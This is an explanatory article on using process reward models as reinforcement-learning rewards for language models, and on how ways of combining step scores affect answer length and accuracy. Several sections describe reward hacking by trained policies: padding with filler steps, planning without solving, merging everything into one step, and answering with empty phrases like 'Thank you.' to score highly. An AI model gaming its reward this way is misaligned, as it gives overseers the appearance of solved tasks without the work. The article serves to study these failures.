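# Process reward models as reinforcement-learning signals: how reward-model quality affects the length and accuracy of the trained policy

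## What is a process reward model, and how does training use it?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, usually one produced by a language model. For example, given a mathematics problem and the first few lines of working, it outputs a score for the latest line. Researchers can use these scores to choose the best of many sampled solutions without changing the language model. They can also use them as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs and making it more likely to produce outputs like those that received high scores.

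Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, affecting the length of its answers as well as their accuracy. Answers may grow longer, or shrink to a line or less, depending on what the scores reward. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, and much of it from small models with openly available weights. *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on systems that look up documents while they reason, notes that PRM research has stayed close to formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct.

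### Policies, outcome rewards and the credit problem

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Models do better on many reasoning tasks when they write out their working before the answer, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step of that working. The division into steps is a convention. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treated every line as a step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, fine-tuned their model to put a line break after each step so that a program could find the boundaries.

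The language model being trained is called the policy. It takes the problem and the text so far and assigns probabilities to what comes next, which can be treated as either a token or a whole step.

The simplest reward is an outcome reward, a single number for the whole answer, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. It is called a verifiable reward when a program compares the final answer with a known one, without a learned model. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model this way on mathematics and code. An outcome reward can also come from a learned outcome reward model (ORM), which predicts whether a complete solution is right. The difference matters when reading older experiments, because some compare a PRM only with an ORM and not with a verifiable reward.

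A single reward at the end of a solution treats all the steps alike. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the seventh contains a sign error, and the final answer is wrong. The reward is 0, and training makes all ten steps less likely, including the six sound ones at the start. If a later slip cancels the sign error, the reward is 1, and training makes both mistakes more likely. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The model can still learn, because sound steps appear in successful answers more often than unsound ones do and the difference shows over many samples, but it learns slowly. Lightman and colleagues add that on hard problems most sampled solutions contain an error somewhere, so a reward of 0 carries little information.

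A model can also reach a right answer through wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues had people check the reasoning behind correct answers, and they found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from a model trained on final answers alone, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with a PRM. This comparison overstates the PRM's benefit, because the second model had first learned from human-written solutions. A model with the same fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning reached 4.4% when an ORM picked among its samples. The human raters also disagreed often enough to make all these figures noisy.

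### What the score means

A PRM is a function of the problem and the solution up to the step in question:

r_t = PRM(problem, step 1, …, step t)

The score r_t usually lies between 0 and 1. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write it as the output of a neural network passed through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into that range. A solution of n steps gets n scores, which must be combined, for example by taking their sum or minimum, into the quantity that training maximises.

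A "step score" can mean either of two probabilities. The first is correctness, the probability that the step, or everything up to it, is free of error. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines the step reward this way. The second is the probability that the solution, continued from that step, will end in the right answer. In reinforcement-learning terms, this second probability is a Q value, the expected final reward given what the policy has written so far.

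In solving 3x + 5 = 20, the step "x is an unknown number" is correct but useless, so its correctness is near 1 but it doesn't change the chance of success. The step "3x = 25" is wrong, but a model that substitutes its result back into the equation may notice the error and recover, so the prospects might still be 0.6. Prospects, unlike correctness, also depend on which model continues the solution. A correct first step on a very hard problem has prospects near 0 if the model can't finish the solution.

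This distinction matters for answer length because a correctness score gives full marks to true statements that don't advance the solution. Lightman and colleagues saw this problem while collecting human labels, before any reinforcement learning. In an early phase, they extended each solution from a step that the annotators had approved, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress towards a solution".

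One remedy is to reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success. A step that raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.3, and a true statement that leaves the chance unchanged earns nothing. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the process reward as this difference.

In practice these meanings overlap. Uesato and colleagues combined them by telling annotators to mark the first step that was either incorrect or impossible to build on without undoing it. They also found that an outcome reward model (ORM) trained only on final answers made step-by-step predictions that agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from. They suspected this might be specific to their dataset.

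### Where the labels come from

The best-known collection of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. It holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative one. The researchers mostly gave them wrong solutions that the current PRM had rated highly, reasoning that each exposed at least one mistake by the PRM. As a result, only 13% of the solutions in that phase ended in a correct answer. All the solutions in the dataset came from one family of models, so a PRM trained on them may have to score rather different text when used with another policy.

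Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with labels computed from sampled continuations. They cut a solution off after step t, had a language model finish it eight times, and counted how many attempts reached the known answer. If three did, the soft label for step t is 3/8, or 0.375, and the hard label is 1 because at least one attempt succeeded. They trained their PRM on hard labels, mainly for convenience. Both kinds of label measure the solution's prospects of reaching the known answer from step t.

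Yuan and colleagues note that the hard label overestimates a step's prospects, since one lucky continuation is enough to mark the step correct, and that the soft label underestimates them on difficult problems when the model writing the continuations is too weak. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 continuations. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting the data and training the PRM takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM.

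**Implicit rewards.** Yuan and colleagues avoid step labels altogether. They take two copies of a language model, freeze one as a reference, and define the reward of a complete answer as

β × log(probability under the trained copy / probability under the reference)

where β is a constant. They then train the first copy so that this quantity is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones, using outcome labels only. The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the reward for the whole answer splits into a part for each token, and adding up the parts within a step gives that step's reward. They prove that the running total up to step t lies between the average and the maximum reward of all the ways in which the reference model might continue. That places it between what soft and hard labels estimate.

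A few groups get labels from formal verification software instead, which Zheng and colleagues list among the automatic methods.

PRMs also differ in what they output. A discriminative PRM reads the solution and scores it directly. A generative PRM first writes a critique of the step and then judges it, often by comparing the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word. The critique may catch errors that a direct score misses, and *PRO-Step* argues that it gives the policy richer feedback, but writing it takes extra compute at every step of every sampled answer. Not all papers use "generative" this way. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* applies the term to a PRM that only predicts a token meaning "no error", without a critique.

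### One training update, with numbers

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler variant of the older proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward a half-finished answer will receive. The value model is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO drops it and compares several answers to the same problem with each other.

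An update begins with sampling. Suppose the policy writes four answers to one problem and only answer A is right. With a verifiable reward the four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

The result is the advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than a baseline, here the group's average. Answer A gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. The right half of the table repeats the calculation with invented PRM scores, averaged over the steps of each answer.

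| Answer | Final answer | Outcome reward | Advantage | Mean step score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 1 | +1.73 | 0.9 | +1.18 |
| B | wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| C | wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0.7 | +0.39 |
| D | wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −1.57 |

The update then multiplies the log-probability of every token by its answer's advantage and adjusts the policy's weights to increase the total. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens with a negative one less likely. With the outcome reward, the policy moves towards A and away from the other three equally. With the step scores, it also moves towards C, whose final answer is wrong. This may be useful if C's reasoning is sound apart from a slip in the last line. But the PRM may just as well have scored C's steps incorrectly, and GRPO makes the same update in either case.

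GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Once the probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, there is no incentive to move it further. The common version, written out in *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long answer spreads the same total push over more tokens. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) instead divides by the number of tokens in the whole group. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every outcome reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal, so *Reasoning Curriculum* discards it. Step scores would usually still differ within such a group, which is one reason to use a PRM.

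In the table, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which discards much of the step-level information a PRM provides. GRPO also has a process-supervised form, which standardises the step scores across the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a token's advantage is then the sum of the standardised scores that follow it, including its own step's score, which is assigned at the end of the step. If an answer's three steps have standardised scores of +0.5, +1.0 and −0.8, the tokens of step 1 get an advantage of +0.7, those of step 2 get +0.2, and those of step 3 get −0.8. The update therefore makes the first two steps more likely and the third less likely.

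### The KL penalty and reward hacking

Thousands of such updates can move a policy far from its starting point. To limit this, the standard objective subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the starting policy. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) estimates the divergence from samples. If q is the reference model's probability for a piece of text divided by the policy's, the estimate is q − log q − 1. This is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.19 when the policy's is twice the reference model's (q = 0.5).

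A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty, and its value varies widely. Wang and colleagues used 0.04. The DeepSeek-AI team used 0.001 in one run with a 32-billion-parameter model, and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the policy move further from its starting point. *Reasoning Curriculum* leaves the penalty out to encourage exploration. Where the penalty is applied can also affect length. PPO normally subtracts it from the reward at each token, and the DeepSeek-AI team note that this may implicitly punish long answers. GRPO instead adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

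The penalty mainly guards against reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without getting better at the task it stands for. Any learned reward model makes mistakes, including scoring some solutions too highly. These overrated solutions may be rare enough to ignore in a random sample, but reinforcement learning makes them more common because it shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. This can happen without any intent on the model's part. The DeepSeek-AI team show a clear case with a helpfulness reward model, which is not a PRM. Over about 700 training steps, the reward rose while the policy's performance on programming-contest problems fell.

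*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that PRMs bring back, at every step, the learned, gameable component that checking answers by program had removed from the reward. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise calls PRM scores a poor choice for the main reward, because policies can exploit systematic quirks in them. This seems right as a default expectation, but it doesn't establish how severe the problem is for a given PRM and combining rule. Answer checking also has a weakness, since it can't detect faulty working behind a correct result.

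### Early history, 2022 to 2025

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first broad comparison of step and outcome feedback in November 2022, using grade-school word problems. In their version of reinforcement learning, the policy proposed 96 candidates for each next step, the process reward model picked one, and the policy then trained on the finished solutions. The trained policy got 12.9% of final answers wrong, compared with 12.7% with an outcome reward model, so step feedback did not improve accuracy in this test.

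In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that step labels had a clear advantage on the harder MATH problems. Their PRM selected a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning, so the result is about choosing among finished samples (best-of-N).

Wang and colleagues did train on step scores that December, using PPO. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on the grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an ORM reached 81.8% and 31.3%, about two points lower on each. They did not run PPO with a verifiable reward. In 2024, DeepSeek introduced GRPO with its DeepSeekMath model, in both an outcome and a process form (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, 2025).

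In January 2025, DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, *DeepSeek-R1*, listed PRMs among its failed attempts. The team's reasons, repeated in the supplement to its later *Nature* paper, were that steps are hard to define in general reasoning and hard to judge, since automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are too slow to scale. The team also wrote that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining it takes computation and complicates the pipeline. It published no measurements with this assessment, and added that its failure did not show the approach to be unworkable.

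Other researchers continued to work on PRMs. Three months later, in *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a new PRM on PRM800K and attributed much of the reward hacking to summing step scores. In 2026, *VeriGate* combined step-level supervision with GRPO, and *BioPRM* extended step checking from mathematics to laboratory protocols in biology.

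## What behaviour does each way of combining step scores reward?

The policy is trained to maximise the return, a single quantity that combines the step scores. The rule for combining them is separate from the PRM, and changing it can reverse what the policy learns even if every step score stays the same. Cheng and colleagues, who presented their method PURE (Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning) at NeurIPS 2025, think the usual rule, summing the scores, is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs.

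### The rules, applied to four solutions

Take a solution with n steps and scores r_1 to r_n. Four invented solutions to the same problem show how the rules differ:

- Solution A has two sound steps and then a wrong one, with scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3.
- Solution B is A with four filler steps before the wrong one. The filler is true but useless, and each piece of it scores 0.95.
- Solution C is one empty but harmless sentence, which scores 0.98.
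- Solution D is complete and correct, with scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9.

If the scores measure correctness, this PRM makes no mistakes, since the only wrong step gets the only low score.

| Rule | Return | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum (here γ = 1) | r_1 + γr_2 + γ²r_3 + … | 2.1 | 5.9 | 0.98 | 2.7 |
| Mean | (r_1 + … + r_n) / n | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | min(r_1, …, r_n) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.9 |
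| Last score | r_n | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| Product | r_1 × r_2 × … × r_n | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Differences | (r_2 − r_1) + … + (r_n − r_{n−1}) | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Only D solves the problem, but no rule ranks it first without a tie. The sum gives the highest score to B, a padded wrong answer. The mean, minimum, last score and product all give the highest score to C, which says nothing. Differences give C and D the same score.

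### Sums and padding

Under a sum, any step with a positive score raises the return. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO on the sum of the step scores plus a reward for a correct final answer. The policy learned to fill its answers with short, pointless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One answer had a return of 146.42. No step could score more than 1, so the answer must have had well over a hundred steps. The PRM gave some of the pointless steps low scores, such as 0.12 for "Step ready." and 0.13 for "Step nothing.", but these still added to the return.

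The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9 and scores of at most 1, the return can't exceed 10 however long the answer gets. That caps the gain from padding but doesn't remove it, since B still gets 4.52 and D only 2.44.

The effect of summing step scores depends heavily on where zero lies on the scale. If scores run from 0 to 1, no step can lower the sum. The model card for *PURE's PRM based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B* describes a scale from −1 to 1, where each score is the probability that the step is right minus the probability that it is wrong. A step that the PRM rates as more likely wrong than right therefore lowers the sum, but harmless filler still raises it. This PRM may reward filler especially well, because its developers counted the "neutral" labels in PRM800K as positive, so it was not trained to score a neutral step below a good one.

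The step reward can also be defined so that its maximum is zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. This logarithm is negative for any probability below 1, so adding a step never raises the return. Summing the logarithms therefore rewards brevity, whereas summing the same PRM's raw scores rewards padding. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so this reward ranks the four solutions in the same order as the product does, with C at −0.02, D at −0.32, A at −1.41 and B at −1.62.

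### Means, minima, products and last scores

Dividing the sum by the number of steps can still reward filler, because a filler step raises the mean whenever it scores above the current average. This is how B gets from 0.70 to 0.84. Gao and colleagues tested this on artificial answers made by repeating parts of a solution. With enough copies of the last sentence, the mean rose above the original solution's. Subtracting a penalty for each step did no better, since it favoured answers padded with nonsense steps or copies of a middle step.

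An extra step can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so padding doesn't increase the reward. It doesn't reduce the reward either, as long as the filler scores above the worst step. When the PRM makes mistakes, however, the minimum favours shorter solutions, because each step is another chance of an undeserved low score. Suppose the PRM wrongly gives a low score to 5% of sound steps, independently of each other. A correct three-step solution then avoids any such error 86% of the time, and a correct twenty-step solution 36% of the time. A policy can therefore raise its expected return by writing fewer steps, or by putting more into each one.

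The product behaves similarly, except that every score below 1 lowers it. Fifty steps at 0.95 have a product of 0.08. In a blog post on PURE, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) give this shrinkage as one reason for choosing the minimum instead. The other is that a product can't handle negative scores, since two wrong steps at −0.5 each would multiply to +0.25.

Using only the last score discards the earlier ones. If we add the sentence "This completes the solution" to A and the PRM scores it 0.9, the minimum stays at 0.3, but the last score rises from 0.3 to 0.9. A PRM that judged the whole solution so far would keep its scores low after an error, but real PRMs do this only partly. The PURE model card gives an example, a four-step solution about plastic flamingos whose second step miscounts the pink ones, so the final answer is 30 instead of 24. The steps score 0.80, 0.19, −0.06 and 0.08, and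 the card treats any score above 0 as correct. The sum (1.00), the mean (0.25) and the last score (0.08) would all pass this wrong solution. The minimum (−0.06) would narrowly reject it, but because of the third step rather than the second, where the error occurs.

### Differences between successive scores

Paying each step for the change in score has a convenient property. When the differences are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel:

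(r_2 − r_1) + (r_3 − r_2) + … + (r_n − r_{n−1}) = r_n − r_1

The sum telescopes, leaving only the last and first scores. Filler in the middle therefore doesn't change the total, which is why A and B both get −0.6.

Most versions also score the bare problem as r_0, so the total is r_n − r_0. *VinePPO* (2024) gives an example in which the scores estimate the chance of success on a problem about complex numbers. The chance is 0.4 before the model writes anything. It stays at 0.4 after an opening line that only announces the next move, rises to 1.0 when the model expands the product correctly, and stays there for the last three steps. The five steps therefore earn 0, 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. An empty answer like C would leave the chance at 0.4 and earn nothing, while the full solution earns 0.6. So differences separate C from D if the scores measure the chance of success, but not if they measure correctness.

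The cancellation is exact only without discounting. If γ is below 1 and the differences include r_0, the total becomes

γ^(n−1) r_n − r_0 + (1 − γ)(r_1 + γr_2 + … + γ^(n−2) r_{n−1})

The last term is a small discounted sum of the intermediate scores, so it restores some of the reward for padding. With γ = 0.99, this term is a hundredth of the ordinary discounted sum.

The direction of the subtraction also affects what a step is rewarded for. Gao and colleagues subtract the next step's score from the current one and drop the score of the final step. The differences then sum to the first step's score, r_1, and they add a separate reward for a correct answer. From step k onwards the differences sum to r_k, so a step is credited with its own score and not with those of later steps. This also stops padding, but it rewards a step for scoring high, whereas the *VinePPO* version rewards it for improving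 on the step before.

### PURE's minimum-based return

In best-of-N selection, researchers often rank the answers by their lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues argue that training should aim at the same quantity. Let w be the worst step in an answer. They define the return from step t as

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 if t > w

Every step up to and including the worst one therefore receives that step's score, on the reasoning that the earlier steps led to it. Later steps receive nothing.

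To avoid rewriting the training code, they transform each score and then add up the results as usual:

r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / [exp(−r_1 / T) + … + exp(−r_n / T)]

The fraction is a weight, and the weights in an answer add up to 1. The step with the lowest score gets the largest weight. The temperature T controls how unequal the weights are. As T approaches 0, the weight on the worst step approaches 1 and the total approaches the minimum score. As T grows, the weights even out and the total approaches the mean.

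PURE uses T = 0.1. For solution A, this puts 99.5% of the weight on the bad step and gives a total of 0.303, against a true minimum of 0.3. Solution B gets 0.307, so the four filler steps add 0.004, compared with 3.8 under the plain sum. At T = 1, the totals would be 0.61 for A and 0.78 for B, so padding would again be rewarded.

The paper compares three temperatures over 230 training steps. T = 0.1 gave an average of 45.6% on five mathematics tests, and both 0.01 and 1.0 gave 42.8%. The paper labels these runs as using step scores and some known answers. But the T = 0.1 results on all five tests match the main results for step scores alone, so one of the labels may be wrong.

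Cheng and colleagues made their PRM by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K, first training only a new output layer and then the whole network. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, which measures how well a PRM finds the first wrong step in a solution. The previous best in the benchmark's own report was 56.5. They trained three policies, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. For each problem, the policy wrote eight answers of up to 8,192 tokens, and they calculated each answer's advantage by comparing it with the other seven.

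The experiments used three kinds of reward: a verifiable reward for every problem, step scores alone, and step scores plus a verifiable reward for a random tenth of the problems. When the step scores were summed, the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, with or without the verifiable reward. By step 80 the policy averaged about 30% on the five tests, down from 39.5% at the start. When the minimum step score was used instead, training stayed stable for at least 200 steps. The table gives the average accuracy for each base model, using the minimum wherever the reward includes step scores.

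| Base model | Before training | Verifiable reward only | Step scores only | Step scores and 10% known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone thus roughly matched verifiable rewards. Runs with step scores also needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, even though the runs on step scores alone used half the learning rate. Each training step takes more compute, however, because a second 7-billion-parameter model has to score every answer.

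The run on step scores alone became unstable at step 270, when the share of correct answers fell sharply while the return from the PRM rose. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only step scores, and they call it inevitable in such runs. Training stayed stable in the run that added known answers for 10% of the problems.

### Three exploits and their causes

The first exploit was to plan without solving. When asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, one policy wrote seven steps with headings that described what to do, ending with "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", but never put in a number. The PRM scored planning steps highly because they contained no errors, and summing the scores widened the gap between them and the solution steps. Cheng and colleagues work through an answer with three planning steps and six solution steps, some of which were wrong.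 Summing gave the planning steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 and all six solution steps negative advantages, so the update trained the policy to plan more and solve less. Taking the minimum (with T = 1) made all nine advantages negative, as a verifiable reward would, but the largest reduction was on the first wrong step.

The second exploit was to write the whole answer as one step. It arose from the baseline used to compute the advantage. In one version, Cheng and colleagues took the average reward per step in the other answers and subtracted it once for every step. Suppose that average is 0.2 and three answers each earn a total of 0.6. The advantage at the first step is then 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 for a one-step answer, 0.6 − 3 × 0.2 = 0 for a three-step answer, and 0.6 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.6 for a six-step answer. When answers earn equal totals, this baseline therefore favours those with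 fewer steps, as long as the average is positive.

The PRM identifies steps by blank lines, so the policy learned to stop writing them. The training curves in *Logs of PURE* show its answers converging to a single, very long step. In one example, the policy calculated the median of a triangle in one unbroken block, assumed a right angle that wasn't there, and got √545 instead of 30. The PRM gave the whole answer a single score. Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum answer length, which is the same for every answer. This exploit would be easy to misread in a length chart, because the number of steps fell while the number of tokens in each step grew.

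The third exploit was to answer mathematics problems without attempting a solution, using only "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response (solution C). Long training runs that used only step scores usually ended this way. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM's architecture, which can't look ahead, so its score for "Thank you." can't reflect that no solution follows.

That explains the sentence's high score, but the answer's high return also depends on how the step scores are combined. Under the minimum, an answer whose only step scores 0.98 gets a return of 0.98, which beats any real solution with a step below 0.98. Under a sum of positive scores, a one-line answer would lose to almost any full solution. Taking the minimum therefore removes the incentive to pad but creates an incentive to stop early. Even an accurate correctness score can't remove this new incentive, because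 the sentence contains no error. Checking the final answer does remove it, which may be why a few known answers helped so much.

### The sudden collapse

Known answers did not always prevent training from collapsing. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the mixed reward but doubled the weight of the step scores. For 360 training steps, the wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than the correct ones, without visible harm. At step 361, the first long, highly repetitive answers with a correct final result appeared. Training had collapsed by step 365.

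They think these answers caused the collapse. The answer check gave them full marks, and the updates then made repetition more likely. The PRM might have caught them if its training data had included such text. Taking the minimum step score doesn't prevent this either, because repeating a sound step doesn't change the lowest score.

The timing fits this account, but the evidence comes from one run, and a follow-up test didn't confirm it. When the team gave the repetitive answers a reward of 0 instead of 1, training collapsed anyway. They attribute this to the policy switching to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition measure could not detect because it only compares strings of text. That is plausible, but the same result would follow if repetition were a symptom of some other instability, such as one caused by doubling the step scores.

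### How much did the minimum contribute?

*Logs of PURE*, the PURE team's own records, provides the strongest evidence against summation as the main cause of collapse. When all 8,000 problems had known answers, training with the plain sum was also stable, and the resulting model averaged 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for the minimum. The choice between them therefore made no clear difference when known answers were plentiful, although the sum caused a collapse when they were few or absent. The minimum is still useful where answers are scarce, which is where a PRM can help most.

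The best average, 53.3%, also reflects a large gain on one small test, AMC23. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixed reward beat the verifiable reward by 5.0 points on average, and AMC23 accounts for 4.5 of those points. The test has about 40 problems, so the rise from 60.0% to 82.5% amounts to nine more correct answers. The average on the other four tests rose from 45.3% to 46.0%.

The paper also reports the best checkpoint from each run. With one saved every 50 steps, a 500-step run has ten to choose from, and one of them could fairly easily score well by chance on a test of 40 problems, where the standard error at 60% accuracy is almost 8 points. For the runs trained on step scores alone, choosing the best checkpoint also means stopping before the hacking starts. Without known answers, it would be hard to tell when that was, because the PRM's return keeps rising.

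The apparent advantage of using 800 known answers rather than 8,000 also comes mostly from AMC23. With 80, 800 and 8,000 known answers, the overall averages were 48.3%, 53.3% and 50.9%, and the AMC23 scores were 65.0%, 82.5% and 72.5%. Without AMC23, the averages are 44.1%, 46.0% and 45.6%. Using 800 answers may well be better than using 80, but there is little reason to think it is better than using 8,000.

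The results for the other two base models are stronger evidence for the mixed reward. Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.8 points higher with it than with the verifiable reward, and gained 4 to 5 points on four of the five tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 2.7 points. None of that gain came from AMC23, but half came from solving two more problems on AIME24, which has even fewer questions. Adding step scores to a few known answers therefore probably helps these small models, by perhaps two to four points.

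### When the arithmetic doesn't settle it

In *VeriGate*, however, a form of sum did better than a product. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy, training on the product of the step scores alone reached 14.2% on MATH-500. Summing the scores from each step onwards before standardising them, which is close to GRPO's process-supervised form, reached 34.0% without verifiable rewards. Ordinary GRPO with verifiable rewards reached 39.8%.

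*VeriGate* proves that its advantages don't change if all these future sums in a group are shifted or scaled by the same amount. Padding can still raise an answer's advantage, because a constant added to every step score raises the sums of longer answers more. If the PRM adds 0.1 to every step score, the future sum rises by 1.0 at the start of a ten-step answer but by only 0.2 at the start of a two-step answer. These runs may instead have avoided collapse because they limited answers to 512 tokens, a sixteenth of what PURE allowed, which left little room for filler.

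The product of step scores does not always score as low as 14.2%. It reached 36.2% when the Math-Shepherd PRM replaced the stronger Qwen one, and with a 7-billion-parameter policy it reached 61.0%, compared with 61.7% for ordinary GRPO.

The product should favour short answers, since each extra step multiplies the return by a number below 1, but this penalty is tiny when scores are close to 1. Ten steps at 0.99 have a product of 0.90, while three steps at 0.9 have a product of 0.73, so slightly higher PRM scores for long, neatly structured writing can outweigh the penalty. Among the wrong answers from product-trained policies, those that the PRM scored highly had more words and more steps than those it scored poorly.

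## Do process reward models prefer longer steps?

In *VeriGate*, the wrong answers that scored highly were longer than those that scored poorly, but this doesn't show that length caused the higher scores. The longer answers may also have been more neatly set out, or have answered different problems. To isolate the effect of length, researchers can score pairs of steps that differ in length but not in content. If the longer version tends to score higher, the PRM has a length bias. This is a separate problem from the padding encouraged by summing step scores, which occurs even when every score is accurate.

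Some PRMs probably have a length bias, at least for some kinds of padding, but the evidence doesn't show that PRMs in general have one. In one test of two widely used PRMs, lengthening a solution lowered its score slightly.

### Padding steps without changing their meaning

The main evidence for a bias toward longer steps comes from *CoLD*, by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025). They lengthened the steps in existing solutions to mathematics problems in two ways. First, they duplicated steps, so that one such as "We have that r = √(0² + 3²) = 3" appeared twice in a row. Second, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to expand each step slightly while keeping its meaning, the number of steps and any mistakes. People compared 300 of the expanded texts with the originals and judged that 95.3% had kept their meaning.

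When the same PRM scored both versions, the longer steps consistently got higher scores. Zheng and colleagues plot the two distributions but don't report the average increase in score, so it is hard to tell how large the bias is.

A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what, can represent length bias in a process reward model (PRM). Its five variables are the step, its length, its correctness, the PRM's score, and noise such as fluency. The step determines both its length and its correctness. Ideally, only correctness would influence the score, and the bias is an additional arrow from length to the score. Length and correctness can still be correlated, because a very short step often contains too little to be valid.

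The padding experiment supports the claim that length affects the score, but less clearly than the graph suggests. Duplication adds repetition as well as length, and rewriting changes the style, so the PRM may be responding to repetition or style rather than to the number of tokens.

### How CoLD corrects the score

CoLD stands for Counterfactually-Guided Length Debiasing. The counterfactual is the score that a step would get from its length alone if its correctness played no part. CoLD estimates this and subtracts it:

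r* = r × b − c × b − α × ℓ

Here r is the PRM's score, b is the output of a second model, the bias estimator, scaled to between 0 and 1, ℓ is the number of tokens in the step, and c and α are constants. The product r × b represents the score with its bias included, and the other two terms represent the part due to length.

**Length penalty.** The term α × ℓ charges for every token. In the main experiments α is 0.0001, so 100 extra tokens cost 0.01.

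The bias estimator is a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which Zheng and colleagues trained to produce outputs that correlate with step length. They wanted it to pick up wordy phrasing as well as token counts, but not whether the mathematics was right, so they scrambled its input by randomly shifting each token's number in the model's vocabulary by up to five places. This garbles the words but keeps the length. Without the scrambling, accuracy in the main test fell from 49.2% to 47.2%.

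The PRM (output r) and the bias estimator (output b) can be trained together on step labels. The objective rewards r × b for matching the labels, penalises any correlation between r and step length, and rewards correlation between b and step length. This took about five hours on four A100 GPUs. A version that needs less compute leaves an existing PRM unchanged and trains only the bias estimator. This took about three hours on one consumer GPU.

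As an example with invented scores, suppose a 50-token step has r = 0.90 and b = 0.3, and a padded version with 100 tokens has r = 0.93 and b = 0.4. The PRM alone would favour the padded version. With c = 1.1, the value that Zheng and colleagues found worked well overall, the corrected scores are

concise: 0.3 × (0.90 − 1.1) − 0.005 = −0.065

padded: 0.4 × (0.93 − 1.1) − 0.010 = −0.078

so the concise version now wins. This depends on c being larger than r. For solutions written by one of the language models they tested, the best value of c was 0.7. Any step with r above 0.7 then gains from a larger b, so for those steps the bias estimator rewards the wordiness that it was meant to penalise.

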